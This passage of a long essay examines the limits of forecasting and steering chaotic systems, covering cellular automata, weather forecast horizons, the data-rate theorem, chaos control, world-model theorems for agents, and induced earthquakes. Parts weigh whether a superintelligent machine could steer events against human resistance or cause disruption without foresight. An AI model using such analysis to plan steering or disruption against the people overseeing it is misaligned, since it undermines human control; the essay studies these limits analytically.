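Israeli and Goldenfeld give a more practical example in rule 184, a crude model of single-lane traffic. A black cell is a car, and it moves one cell to the right whenever the next cell is empty. If we group the cells in pairs and label each pair by how many cars it holds, the labels again follow a rule of their own. The three labels correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam, so we can follow the jams without tracking each car.

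They found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules, but a coarse-graining can be exact and still carry very little information. Rule 110, for example, can carry out any computation that a computer can, which makes some questions about its future undecidable. One of its coarse-grainings records only whether a block of five cells is white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so after the first step the answer is always no, and the forecast is always correct but almost useless. Other coarse-grainings of rule 110 keep much more information, but they merge only a small proportion of the possible blocks, and the resulting system behaves in as complicated a way as the original.

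The 240 cases show that irreducibility in a system's details doesn't determine whether a useful summary of it is predictable. For each system, somebody has to find a summary and then check whether it contains what they wanted to know.

The 16 failures also don't prove that these rules have no coarse-graining. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected, but didn't know, that their search had just run out of computing power. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a better algorithm that could check blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop. They found 56 previously missed coarse-grainings between pairs of rules, but none for the 16. Whether any of the 16 has a coarse-graining with larger blocks is still unknown.

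### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Failing to find a way to predict something doesn't prove that there isn't one. Heninger derived the pinball limit from the rules of his game, but the two-week limit on weather forecasts comes from experiments with models of the atmosphere, so it can change when the models do.

Ordinary chaos doesn't imply a fixed limit on prediction. By the formula for error growth, a forecaster who keeps reducing her starting error can predict as far ahead as she likes, although each extra day takes more effort than the last. A fixed limit needs a stronger assumption, such as the one Lorenz made in 1969, that errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose an error takes 5 days to spread from features 500 km wide to features 1,000 km wide, 2.5 days to spread from 250 km to 500 km, and so on, with each smaller step taking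 half as long. The total is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, which never exceeds 10 days, however small the feature in which the error began. Under that assumption, measuring ever smaller features would not extend the forecast past 10 days.

(The numbers here are invented to show the reasoning. Real estimates have to come from a model of the atmosphere.)

According to Vonich and Hakim, recent papers find Lorenz's 1969 model a good illustration but a poor tool for estimating the actual limit. It leaves out friction-like losses of energy and the process that creates storms outside the tropics, and Lorenz later accepted this criticism. Researchers have since relied on "perfect twin" experiments, in which they run a detailed model twice from almost identical starting states and measure how long the two forecasts take to drift as far apart as they ever will. The difference stopped growing after 17 days in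 the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. These figures, like those for the Madden-Julian Oscillation, measure how well a model can predict its own behaviour.

Vonich and Hakim asked how long changes to the starting state could still improve a forecast of the real weather. To fit each starting state to the weather that followed, they ran GraphCast from the best available reconstruction of the atmosphere, compared its forecast with the actual weather at six-hour intervals, and calculated which small changes to the start would have reduced the error. They repeated this hundreds of times, gradually extending the period from 2 to 32 days. On 61 dates in 2020, the resulting forecasts remained measurably better than ordinary ones for 33 days, which is the source of the claim of skill "beyond 30 days". The 27.5-day figure mentioned earlier is based on a stricter standard.

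Fitting with hindsight can make a system look more predictable than it was. Suppose someone bumps a pinball table during the sixth bounce. Nobody could have predicted the bump from the launch. But a slightly different launch would usually have sent the ball along nearly the same path on a table nobody bumped, because pinball is so sensitive to the launch that a tiny change at the start can have much the same effect as a small disturbance later. Someone who searches for that launch afterwards will find it, and may conclude that the whole path was predictable. Similarly, a starting state for the weather that is fitted to later observations may contain information about disturbances that hadn't happened yet.

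Vonich and Hakim have some evidence that their fits are more than this. The changes they made were about as large as the usual errors in such reconstructions. On average, the changes also formed a sensible pattern that strengthened the circulation of air in the tropics, and independent weather balloon measurements suggest that the reconstruction makes part of that circulation too weak. But adding this average correction to every starting state reduced the forecast error by only 1–2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from changes specific to each date. For periods beyond 14 days, the changes also became too fine for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent well enough, so Vonich and Hakim had to switch to a format with more than twice as many digits, a level of precision that no weather station's measurements reach.

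GraphCast may well be predictable for longer than the atmosphere is, because it lacks the burst of rapid small-scale error growth that is supposed to set the two-week limit. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig ran a perfect-twin experiment on Pangu-Weather, another machine-learning model. Vonich and Hakim report that its errors doubled about once a day, as in models based on physics, but without that burst. They found the same in GraphCast. The version they used divides the world into squares one degree across, roughly 110 km at the equator, so it can't represent a thunderstorm.

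They answer that the fitted forecasts matched the real weather, not just another run of the same model. If small-scale errors ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks, they argue, no starting state should have given an accurate forecast for a month. They suggest that small-scale errors may only weakly affect the large-scale pattern, in which case the models lose little by leaving out the rapid growth of those errors. This would be more convincing if the starting states had been found without hindsight. The experiment shows that GraphCast can follow a month of real large-scale weather from a suitable start, but not whether the atmosphere's state on the first day determined that month. Hassanzadeh and colleagues, writing in 2026, still treat as open whether the missing butterfly effect is a "feature" of these models or a bug.

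*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) notes that only GraphCast has produced the result so far, so a further test would be to repeat the fitting with other models. The paper also gives a theorem in which the horizon equals the information the starting state contains about a pattern, divided by the rate at which chaos destroys that information. Slowly changing patterns therefore stay predictable for longer. If these patterns belong to the atmosphere and not to GraphCast, the theorem implies that fitting other models should extend their forecasts by a similar amount.

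## Steering a system that cannot be forecast far ahead

In Heninger's version of pinball, the player launches the ball and then only watches. Heninger nevertheless draws a conclusion about skill in general, that a player who can't foresee the ball's path can't plan for reliably good results. Since no intelligence can forecast more than about a dozen bounces, he thinks chaos limits how well anyone can play.

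Critics of the essay replied that good pinball players do perform consistently well. One claimed, without a source, that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop only when they are exhausted. Heninger had already conceded much of this. Near the end of the essay, he writes that professionals catch the ball with a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They try to keep it out of the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. He calls this a good strategy, though it makes for a boring game.

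The two sides mostly agree about pinball but disagree about what it shows. However well someone launches the ball, there is a limit to how long they can keep it among the three disks. The critics are right that this doesn't limit the score, because professionals can score highly by forecasting just one shot at a time, from the flipper to the ramp and back.

The critics also made a stronger claim, that a player who could touch the ball between bounces could leave it among the disks and still control it. Engineers call this feedback, which means observing a system and correcting it while it runs. The launch is an open-loop action, meaning that it is fixed in advance. Heninger's own numbers are enough to test the claim.

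### Correcting at every bounce

Suppose each bounce multiplies the error by five, and the player wants the ball to go back and forth between two of the disks. A camera locates the ball to within 0.1 mm, and a device nudges it onto the intended path. The remaining error of 0.1 mm grows to 0.5 mm by the next bounce, when the camera measures again and the device corrects the path again. The error never exceeds 0.5 mm, however many times the ball bounces.

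We can compare the two tasks by counting bits, where one bit of information halves an uncertainty. Cancelling a fivefold growth in uncertainty takes log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.3 bits. To forecast n bounces from the launch, the player therefore needs about 2.3n extra bits of precision in her first measurement, or 232 bits for 100 bounces. To predict the ball's final position to within a centimetre, she would have to measure its starting position to within a distance about 10<sup>62</sup> times smaller than an atom. With feedback she also uses about 232 bits over the 100 bounces, but she collects them with an ordinary camera at about 2.3 bits per bounce.

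She can also correct less often if she measures more accurately. The next table shows how precise each measurement has to be to keep the error below 0.5 mm.

| Bounces between corrections | Precision needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 mm |
| 2 | 0.02 mm |
| 4 | 0.0008 mm |
| 8 | 0.000001 mm |
| 12 | About a fiftieth of the width of an atom |

No one can achieve the last row, as Heninger's result shows. A player with a crude camera and quick hands can do something that a far more intelligent player cannot do by acting only once.

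### The data-rate theorem

Control theorists have proved that every unstable system has a minimum like the 2.3 bits per bounce in this example. The result is known as the data-rate theorem. Someone can hold the system at a chosen state only if

R > Σ log<sub>2</sub>|λ<sub>i</sub>|, adding up over every i for which |λ<sub>i</sub>| is at least 1

R is the average number of bits that reach the controller per time step. The system's modes are the independent ways it can drift from the chosen state. If nobody intervenes, a small drift in mode i is multiplied by λ<sub>i</sub> in each step. (In the previous section, λ stood for the Lyapunov exponent, which is the natural logarithm of an average multiplier of this kind.) A drift may change direction from one step to the next, so the vertical bars indicate that only the size of the multiplier counts.

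Suppose a system has three modes whose multipliers are 5, 2 and 0.5. The controller needs 2.3 bits per step for the first mode and 1 for the second, or 3.3 in total. It needs none for the third, because a drift in that mode halves at each step without correction.

*Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) credits Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter with proving the condition for systems with several modes and disturbances of limited size. Girish Nair and Robin Evans then showed that, when disturbances can be of any size, the same rate is required to keep the average squared error from growing without limit.

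Nair, Evans and colleagues give a simple argument for this in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*. The states that the system might be in, given what the controller knows, form a region with a certain volume. In each step, the unstable modes stretch this region by the product of their multipliers, and a message of R bits tells the controller which of 2<sup>R</sup> parts of the region the system is in. If the product is greater than 2<sup>R</sup>, the region keeps growing. The controller can't prevent this by pushing harder, because a push moves the whole region without shrinking it.

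This is an impossibility theorem about steering. No controller, however intelligent, can hold the system in place if information arrives too slowly. But the required rate, R, does not rise with how long the controller wants to hold it there. In forecasting, by contrast, each further step ahead is harder to achieve than the last.

Nair and colleagues extend the theorem from linear systems to a large class of nonlinear ones, but only for holding the system at a point where it could in principle stay, and only with a sensor that sees the whole state and sends its messages without errors. They also assume that the controller can push as hard as it needs to, and they place no limit on its computing power. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) adds that, for nonlinear systems, holding the state at a point, keeping it inside a region,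 and bringing it under control from anywhere are different problems. We therefore can't calculate how many bits it would take to control the weather by adding up the atmosphere's multipliers.

### Small pushes on a chaotic system

Long before anyone asked the question about superintelligence, scientists disagreed about whether chaos could be controlled. Dubé and Després (1999), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, quote a slogan of the mathematician John von Neumann from about 1950: "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in lectures in 1985 that this was a mistake, because small disturbances to a chaotic motion lead only to other chaotic motions, never to a stable one.

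Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to do what Dyson had thought impossible. They started from the fact that a chaotic system typically has an infinite number of periodic orbits hidden in its motion. If the system were exactly on one of these orbits, it would repeat the same cycle for ever. The orbits are unstable, so it never stays on one for long, but it passes close to them again and again. Their method has five steps:

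1. Record the system's behaviour and find some of its periodic orbits. This takes only measurements, so the controller doesn't have to know the equations.
2. Choose the orbit on which the system does what the controller wants.
3. Measure how small departures from that orbit grow or shrink, and how the orbit shifts when the controller slightly changes something adjustable, such as a voltage.
4. Wait until the system comes close to the orbit by itself.
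5. Change the adjustable quantity slightly, by just enough to cancel the growing part of the departure on the next pass. Repeat this on every pass.

Dubé and Després compare the last step to bringing a ball bearing to rest on a saddle, where the ball rolls back towards the middle in one direction and away from it in the other.

The fish stock from the previous section, which follows the rule 4x(1 − x), makes a convenient example. A stock of exactly 75% reproduces itself, which makes it the simplest kind of periodic orbit, but any departure doubles in a year. Suppose that a manager can raise or lower the growth rate, which is normally 4, by up to 3% a year through feeding. For a system with a single variable, Dubé and Després give the correction as

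change in growth rate = −(U / V) × departure

where U is the factor that multiplies a departure in one step, and V is how much next year's stock responds to a change in the growth rate. Here U is −2 and V is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so the manager should change the growth rate by 10.7 times the departure. The next table starts with a stock of 76%, which is one percentage point too high.

| Year | Stock left alone | Stock with control | Change to that year's growth rate |
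| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 76.0% | 76.0% | +2.7% |
| 1 | 73.0% | 74.9% | −0.3% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 66.6% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 39.1% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

After two years the corrections are too small to show in the table. By the data-rate theorem, a multiplier of 2 requires a little over one bit of information a year, slightly more than the answer to "is the stock above 75%?" provides. Because the manager controls the stock, she now knows roughly what it will be in year 30, although nobody could have forecast that for an uncontrolled stock.

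The drawback is the wait in step 4. If the manager can change the growth rate by at most 3%, she can start only when the stock is between about 73.9% and 76.1%. The stock is in that range in fewer than 2% of years, and those years tend to cluster, so she may have to wait a century or more. With a limit of 0.3%, the wait would be about ten times as long. Ott and colleagues derived a general formula for how the average wait grows as the permitted changes shrink. They tested it on a standard chaotic model with two variables, starting from 128 random states for each setting, and found good agreement apart from some scatter.

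Random disturbances that stay small enough leave the control intact. An occasional larger one throws the system off its orbit, and the system then wanders chaotically until it comes close to the orbit again. The method is useful only if these larger disturbances are rare.

They even call chaos "a great advantage". Small changes to a system that already repeats itself can alter its cycle only slightly. But a chaotic system passes near many different cycles, and it is so sensitive that the same small changes can hold it on any of them or switch it from one to another. That sensitivity also prevents long-range forecasts.

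Experimenters soon confirmed the method on real systems, and Dubé and Després declared that von Neumann's dream "had become reality". That is true of the systems they had in mind, but von Neumann also hoped to control the weather, which has far more variables. Auerbach, Grebogi and colleagues (1992), who included all three inventors of the method, wrote that the early techniques face "a fundamental problem" in systems with many variables, and proposed a version that models only one or a few of the variables.

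### Keeping simulated weather in one regime

The best-known attempt to apply these ideas to weather uses Lorenz's 1963 model. Its three variables trace a path shaped like a butterfly's wings. The state loops around one wing for a while, then crosses to the other at times that are hard to predict. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tried to keep the state on one wing for as long as possible.

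They ran one copy of the model to play the part of nature. The controller could not see its true state and received only noisy measurements of it, at intervals of eight time steps. (One loop around a wing takes about 75 steps.) The controller then repeated the following cycle:

1. Combine the new measurements with earlier forecasts to produce three slightly different estimates of the current state.
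2. Run a forecast from each of them, about four loops ahead.
3. If none of the three forecasts crosses to the other wing, do nothing until the next measurements arrive.
4. If at least one does, compare it with a forecast that stays. Use the difference between the two to choose the direction of a small push, and apply a push of fixed size to nature at each of the next seven steps.

Each test ran for 8,000 steps, or more than a hundred loops, and counted as a success only if the state never left its wing. For each size of push, Miyoshi and Sun ran the test from 40 different starting points. In the tests reported below, the controller could measure and push all three variables.

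| Size of each push | As a share of the typical measurement error | Successes out of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 1.4% | 2 |
| 0.03 | 2.1% | 39 |
| 0.04 | 2.8% | 37 |
| 0.05 | 3.5% | 39 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 33 |
| 0.3 | 21% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 21 |

The controller almost always succeeded with pushes far smaller than the errors in its own measurements. But it rarely succeeded when its forecasts reached less than about two and a half loops ahead, which is roughly how long the state takes to cross over. Forecasts of four loops, constantly renewed, were enough to control the system for over a hundred loops.

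The direction of the pushes mattered more than their strength, and random pushes achieved little. Small pushes worked by accumulating over many steps, so a single one was not enough. Stronger pushes did worse because the controller often acted on false alarms. An unnecessary push of 0.05 is harmless, but one of 0.5 is about half as large as the system's own movement in a step.

Better knowledge of the current state didn't always help either. When the controller could measure only one of the three variables, the errors in its estimates were nearly three times as large, yet it succeeded in all 40 tests for every push size from 0.03 to 0.1. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024), which repeats the experiment and proposes a different controller, suggests a likely reason, which is that Miyoshi and Sun's method compares a forecast that crosses with one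 that stays, so it needs estimates spread widely enough to produce both.

Later work has used slightly larger models. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used small pushes to prevent extreme events in a model whose variables are arranged in a ring, like points around a circle of latitude. The controller had only partial, imperfect observations of the system. Nagai, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested Miyoshi and Sun's approach against an established engineering method that repeatedly recalculates the best series of pushes, because it was still unclear how the two compared.

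*Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026) aims instead to restore a model's climate, in the previous section's sense, without making its weather follow a particular path. It changes the strength of the force that drives an eight-variable version of the ring model, which alters the set of states the model visits in the long run. A controller based on a type of neural network then brings the model back close to its original set of states.

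None of this shows that anyone could control real weather. These models have between three and a few dozen variables, while a weather forecast tracks millions. In Miyoshi and Sun's experiment, the forecasts also used the same equations as the simulated nature, and no forecaster has the exact equations of the atmosphere. A push in their simulation changes the variables directly, whereas a real one would have to move air. Miyoshi and Sun say our engineering may be too weak for this. Existing weather modification, such as dropping dry ice into clouds, works only in air already saturated with moisture, and they describe its success as limited.

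### What steering requires

The examples so far all assume that the controller can keep acting. If a pinball player can only launch the ball, a camera that tracks it afterwards does not help. The limits on forecasting apply in full to a plan that nobody can correct once it is under way.

The controller must also sense and act quickly, and in the right place. AI Impacts argues that controlling a chaotic system requires sending in signals of the same kind as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, before those disturbances have grown too large. If the brain amplifies the random motion of its atoms, complete control of a brain would require atom-sized corrections inside it more than once a second. AI Impacts concludes that complete control is impossible. That seems right, but few goals require complete control. The conclusion would also be weaker if groups of neurons average out the atomic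 noise, because most of the remaining disturbances would then come from a person's surroundings, which other people can influence.

Steering also requires large enough corrections. Suppose the device on the pinball table can shift the ball by at most 2 mm at each bounce. If the ball is 0.5 mm off its path, the error grows to 2.5 mm and the device reduces it to 0.5 mm again, so the ball stays under control. If the ball starts 0.6 mm off, the error grows to 3 mm and the device can reduce it only to 1 mm. The next bounce increases the error to 5 mm, and the ball is soon lost, however accurately the device measures its position.

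A comment under Heninger and Johnson's essay claims that anyone who can influence a chaotic system "even a tiny bit" could largely control it as far ahead as she liked, given precise enough measurements and models. Ott and colleagues showed something close to this, but the comment leaves out the wait for the system to come within range and the effect of noise. On the pinball table, a random bump of more than 2 mm at every bounce would make the device fail, however well the player understood the game.

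A less ambitious goal can be easier to reach. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) describes a controller that aims only to keep Lorenz's model from falling into one of its attractors, and otherwise lets it move freely. But if the controller's pushes can't reach a strength of about 0.055 in the model's units, there is no set of states within which it is guaranteed to keep the system.

An opponent makes steering harder. Suppose a second player wants the ball to escape and can shift it by up to 1 mm at each bounce. The first player can now shift the ball by only 1 mm more than her opponent can, so she loses control once the error exceeds 0.25 mm instead of 0.5 mm. If the opponent can shift the ball by 2 mm, as she can, or by 1 mm twice as often, any error will grow until the ball escapes. Whether a machine could steer events against human resistance therefore depends heavily on which side notices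 and reacts faster and which has more power to act, and the growth rate of small errors alone doesn't determine the outcome.

Changing the system can sometimes avoid these requirements. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over at the slightest disturbance. Vibrating its pivot up and down fast enough removes the instability, so the pendulum stays upright with no sensor and no corrections. A pinball player could similarly fit a rail between two disks. The rules of pinball forbid this, but someone controlling a real process may be free to modify it.

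### What an agent has to know

Corrections also have to push the system in the right direction. If the fishery manager in the earlier example believed that feeding made the stock shrink, she would respond to a stock of 76% by feeding less, which would lower the growth rate. Next year's stock would then be about 71%. Her correction would have widened the gap from the target from one percentage point to four, while doing nothing would have widened it to two.

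This suggests a version of line 1 that might be true, in which successful action requires knowing how the world responds to that action. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) prove something of this kind. They asked whether an AI system could become good at a wide range of tasks without learning a model of its environment.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads to the next state with a fixed probability. The agent can see the current state, can get from any state to any other, and always has at least two actions to choose from. It receives goals of up to n steps to complete in order, such as "fetch the part, then fit it, then test the machine". Some goals offer an alternative, such as "or else find an engineer". The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least (1 − δ)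 times the best chance any agent could have, so δ measures how far it may fall short.

The theorem says that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can work out the environment's probabilities. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, the estimate satisfies

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof is a reduction, like the one that turned an eavesdropper into a predictor of pseudorandom bits. As a rough illustration, suppose a robot has a key that sometimes jams, and we want to know how often it opens the lock. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways: in 100 attempts, the lock opens at most 30 times, or it opens more than 30 times. The robot must commit to one before it starts, and a competent robot will pick whichever is more likely. We then change the 30 to other numbers and see where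 its choice switches. If it switches at around 70, the key works about 70% of the time. More attempts give a finer estimate, which is why the error shrinks as n grows. A less competent robot may choose wrongly when the two options are almost equally likely, which makes the estimate less precise.

The next table gives the largest possible error for an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate.

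| Steps in the longest goals (n) | Error if P is 50% | Error if P is 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | 10.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 501 | 3.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 5,001 | 1.1 points | 0.2 points |

An agent that can handle very long tasks must have accurate probabilities for common events, but it can be badly wrong about rare ones. For example, an agent that handles goals of 501 steps might treat a 1% chance as almost 2%.

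The agent only has to know the probabilities. Suppose one step of a task succeeds only if a certain atom decays within its half-life, which has a probability of 50%. The agent must know that the probability is about 50%, but it doesn't need to know whether the atom will decay, because the theorem compares it with the best possible agent, which doesn't know either. General competence therefore requires statistical prediction of what each action will lead to, one step at a time, but not the exact prediction that the results about chaos and quantum chance rule out.

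The theorem is about agents that can achieve many different goals, so it doesn't apply to an agent with only one. One of Heninger's critics gave an example of such an agent, which has two doors to choose from. Behind one is total chaos, and behind the other is the largest reward available. The agent's best policy is always to take the second door, which it can do without knowing anything about the first. An agent covered by the theorem would also be able to achieve some goals that lie behind the first door. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it is optimal. A specialised machine could therefore be effective, or dangerous, without a general model of the world.

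An experiment tested the idea on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The probabilities recovered from the agents were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem covers only environments that the agent can see completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

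Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can't be reliably good at long tasks of many kinds in a world whose workings it has not learned, so training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world. Chaos can make the model hard to learn, but so can scarce data, hidden important causes, and probabilities that change before anyone has measured them. If nobody can learn the model in advance, the agent has to learn by acting, and it can learn only as fast as the world responds. For example, a manager who did not know how her fish respond to feeding would get one new observation a year, however intelligent she was.

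## Causing disruption without foreseeing its details

The manager who held her fish stock at 75% needed a new measurement every year. Someone could spoil her work without any measurements, by changing the feeding at random or keeping the yearly count from reaching her. The stock would soon be as chaotic as before, even though the saboteur couldn't predict its size in any later year.

Disruption here means pushing a system out of its working states without choosing which failed state follows. This usually requires much less knowledge than steering the system does, and a theorem about control helps explain why.

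### Turning a dial without seeing it

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much a controller can gain by observing a system. They measured uncertainty by entropy. If a system is equally likely to be in any of N states, its entropy is log<sub>2</sub> N bits. Their result is

ΔH<sub>closed</sub> ≤ ΔH<sub>open</sub> + I

where I is the number of bits the controller learns about the system's state by observing it. ΔH<sub>closed</sub> is the amount by which it reduces the entropy when it acts on what it has learned, and ΔH<sub>open</sub> is the most it could achieve by acting blind. Each bit of observation therefore improves the reduction by one bit at most.

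A dial with eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, is hidden behind a cover. It is equally likely to be at any of them, so its entropy is 3 bits. People can turn the dial by some number of places, but they can't do anything else to it. A turn moves the eight possible positions to eight distinct positions, all still equally likely, so ΔH<sub>open</sub> is zero. Only looking at the dial can reduce the uncertainty.

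| What someone knows about the dial | Bits | Best chance of setting it to 0 | Chance of moving it off its present setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 in 8 | Certain |
| Which half it is in | 1 | 1 in 4 | Certain |
| Which quarter it is in | 2 | 1 in 2 | Certain |
| Its exact position | 3 | Certain | Certain |

Suppose the dial controls a machine that runs only at position 5, and the owner has set it there. A stranger who knows nothing about the setting can stop the machine by turning the dial one place. The theorem limits how far anyone can reduce uncertainty, not how far they can increase it. In the same way, the eavesdropper corrupted a message she couldn't read by flipping one bit.

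If the stranger turns the dial by a random number of places, from one to seven, the owner needs log<sub>2</sub> 7 (about 2.8) bits of information to know how far to turn it back. She can get that information by lifting the cover, so the stranger has gained very little. How much advantage a person who disrupts a system has over the person who repairs it depends on how hard it is to find out what has gone wrong.

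How easily a system can be disrupted also depends on the share of its possible states in which it works, which an earlier section called μ(B). If the machine ran at every position except one, a random turn would stop it only one time in seven. Disruption is easy when μ(B) is small, and designers can make it harder by increasing μ(B).

### Force in place of knowledge

We can now add a lever that sends the dial to 0 from any position. Someone who pulls it doesn't need to know the dial's position, because the lever itself removes all 3 bits of uncertainty. Similarly, a security guard can empty a building by ringing the fire alarm, without knowing where anybody is.

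Touchette and Lloyd call actions like using the lever dissipative, meaning that such actions bring many starting states to fewer final ones. Turning the dial only rearranges the states. By the second law of thermodynamics, the controller or its surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the system loses, for example through heat.

A less powerful tool can replace part of the knowledge needed to reach 0. Suppose there are two levers. The first moves the dial to 0 from any position between 0 and 3, the second does so from any position between 4 and 7, and each does nothing from the other positions. Someone who knows which half the dial is in can choose the right lever and be certain of reaching 0, so they need only one bit of information instead of the three needed to get there by turning the dial.

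Cases like this led to a small correction of the theorem. Touchette and Lloyd's later *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* defines ΔH<sub>open</sub> as the best blind reduction from any starting distribution, not only the actual one. Neither lever removes 2 bits when all eight positions are possible, but the right one does once someone knows which half the position is in. Adding the 1 bit from observation gives the full 3 bits.

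A more intelligent controller is still subject to the bound. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* notes that limits derived in this way hold for any controller that acts only on what it has already observed, including controllers based on machine learning. But intelligence might help someone find a tool that requires less knowledge, and the bound doesn't restrict that. So an argument that a machine could never achieve something because it could never know enough must also show that no tool would make the knowledge unnecessary.

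### A single push and a lasting change

Small pushes to a chaotic system have large effects later, but they are a poor way to do deliberate harm because the person pushing can't predict whether those effects will be harmful. In the fish model from an earlier section, a poacher who reduced the stock from 30.01% of its maximum to 30.00% would nearly quadruple the stock in year 12. He couldn't have known this, and he might as easily have reduced the stock that year. His poaching also wouldn't change the share of years that the stock spends at each level in the long run.

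Changing the system's rules, by contrast, can make its future easier to predict. Suppose pollution permanently lowers the growth rate from 4 to 0.9, so that next year's stock is 0.9x(1 − x). The stock now shrinks by at least a tenth every year, and in year 30 it will be below 1% of its maximum, whatever its size today. This forecast requires no measurement of the stock, yet it is far more precise than any forecast for the undisturbed stock.

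A lasting change can thus have a predictable effect on a system whose path is unpredictable. Foreseeing that effect requires knowing how the change alters the long-run frequencies, but not knowing the system's current state.

The manager's yearly corrections, which held the stock at 75%, work only while they continue. When Touchette and Lloyd switched off the control in a simulation of a similar population, the instability returned immediately. By contrast, pollution that lowers the growth rate keeps reducing the stock for as long as the pollution lasts, and nobody has to monitor the stock.

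### Earthquakes in Oklahoma

Something close to this experiment happened by accident in Oklahoma. Oil wells there brought up about ten gallons of water for every gallon of oil, and the oil companies disposed of the water by injecting it deep underground. According to the American Geosciences Institute's *Induced Seismicity from Oil and Gas Operations*, disposal rose from 1 million barrels a day in 2010 to almost 3 million in 2014. The water raises the pressure inside existing faults, which counteracts the friction that holds them in place. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *Oklahoma has had a surge of earthquakes since 2009*, compares this to an air hockey table, where the puck slides freely only when the air is on.

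Before 2009, Oklahoma usually had one or two earthquakes above magnitude 3 a year, according to the USGS publication *2016 update on induced earthquakes in the United States* (Petersen, 2016). The table's later counts come from the American Geosciences Institute and from OK Energy Today's *Number of strong earthquakes continues to drop in Oklahoma* (2020), which uses the state survey's records.

| Year | Earthquakes in Oklahoma of about magnitude 3 or more |
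| --- | --- |
| Typical year before 2009 | 1 or 2 |
| 2014 | 579 |
| 2015 | 903 |
| 2016 | 623 |
| 2018 | 203 |
| 2019 | 62 |

Counts differ slightly between catalogues, and one later study gives 888 earthquakes for 2015. Figures for the whole central and eastern United States show the same pattern. USGS's *Induced earthquakes overview* gives an average of 25 a year from 1973 to 2008, 1,010 in 2015 and 130 in 2019.

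Nobody could predict the individual earthquakes. According to USGS, there is still no definitive way to tell whether a planned disposal well will trigger earthquakes large enough to worry about. The United States has roughly 40,000 such wells for oil and gas waste, and only a small fraction have triggered earthquakes of that size, which can occur ten miles or more from the well. USGS could still publish a one-year hazard forecast for 2016, because this required only earthquake rates. The forecast assumed that recent rates would roughly continue, but the number of earthquakes in Oklahoma fell by almost a third that year, partly because people had begun to inject less waste.

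The regulators who reduced the number of earthquakes didn't need to predict individual ones either. Injection into the deepest layer of sedimentary rock peaked in March 2015, at about 16 million cubic metres a month. The Oklahoma Corporation Commission, in *Oklahoma’s efforts to limit powerful earthquakes receives national recognition* (2024), reports that it has since issued 33 directives, which reduced the volumes at some wells and shut others. It also made companies fill the bottoms of some wells with cement, so that the water entered farther from the hard rock beneath. The Seismological Society of America's *Plugged Wells and Reduced Injection Lower Induced Earthquake Rates in Oklahoma* (2024) describes a study in which Robert Skoumal of USGS and colleagues estimated that the 2024 earthquake rate would have been about 4.4 times higher without the cement. That figure comes from a model,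 and lower oil production also accounts for part of the decline. But companies and regulators both changed the earthquake rate by changing the injection, although the companies did so unintentionally.

This case shows that people can cause more earthquakes without being able to predict them, but it is evidence only about how often earthquakes happen. Most of the earthquakes were too small to do damage. A magnitude 5.6 earthquake in 2011 severely damaged several houses and school buildings near the town of Prague, but nobody could have chosen the town or the day.

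Climate change is a larger example. By burning fossil fuels, people have changed how often each kind of weather occurs, although nobody could have predicted which heatwaves or floods would follow. This harm is also harder to undo. Oklahoma's earthquakes became much rarer within four years, although there were still 62 in 2019, compared with two in 2008. Much of the carbon dioxide people have released, however, will stay in the air for centuries.

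### Repeated attempts

Someone who can't foresee whether an attempt will succeed may be able to make many. If each has a 2% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 87%

Someone who makes many attempts may have a good chance of succeeding at least once without predicting which attempt will work. But this relies on the strong assumption that the attempts are independent. A thief whose key opens 2% of locks has an 87% chance of opening at least one of 100 unrelated locks. If he tries the key 100 times in the same lock, his chance is still 2%.

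The calculation also assumes that nobody learns from the failures. Defenders might study each failed attempt and reduce the next one's chance of success by a tenth, to 1.8%, then 1.62%, and so on. Attackers can learn too, so the last column of the table shows the results if each failure instead raises the next attempt's chance of success by a tenth.

| Attempts | Nobody learns | Defenders learn | Attackers learn |
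| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 12% | 28% |
| 20 | 33% | 16% | 70% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% | Over 99% |

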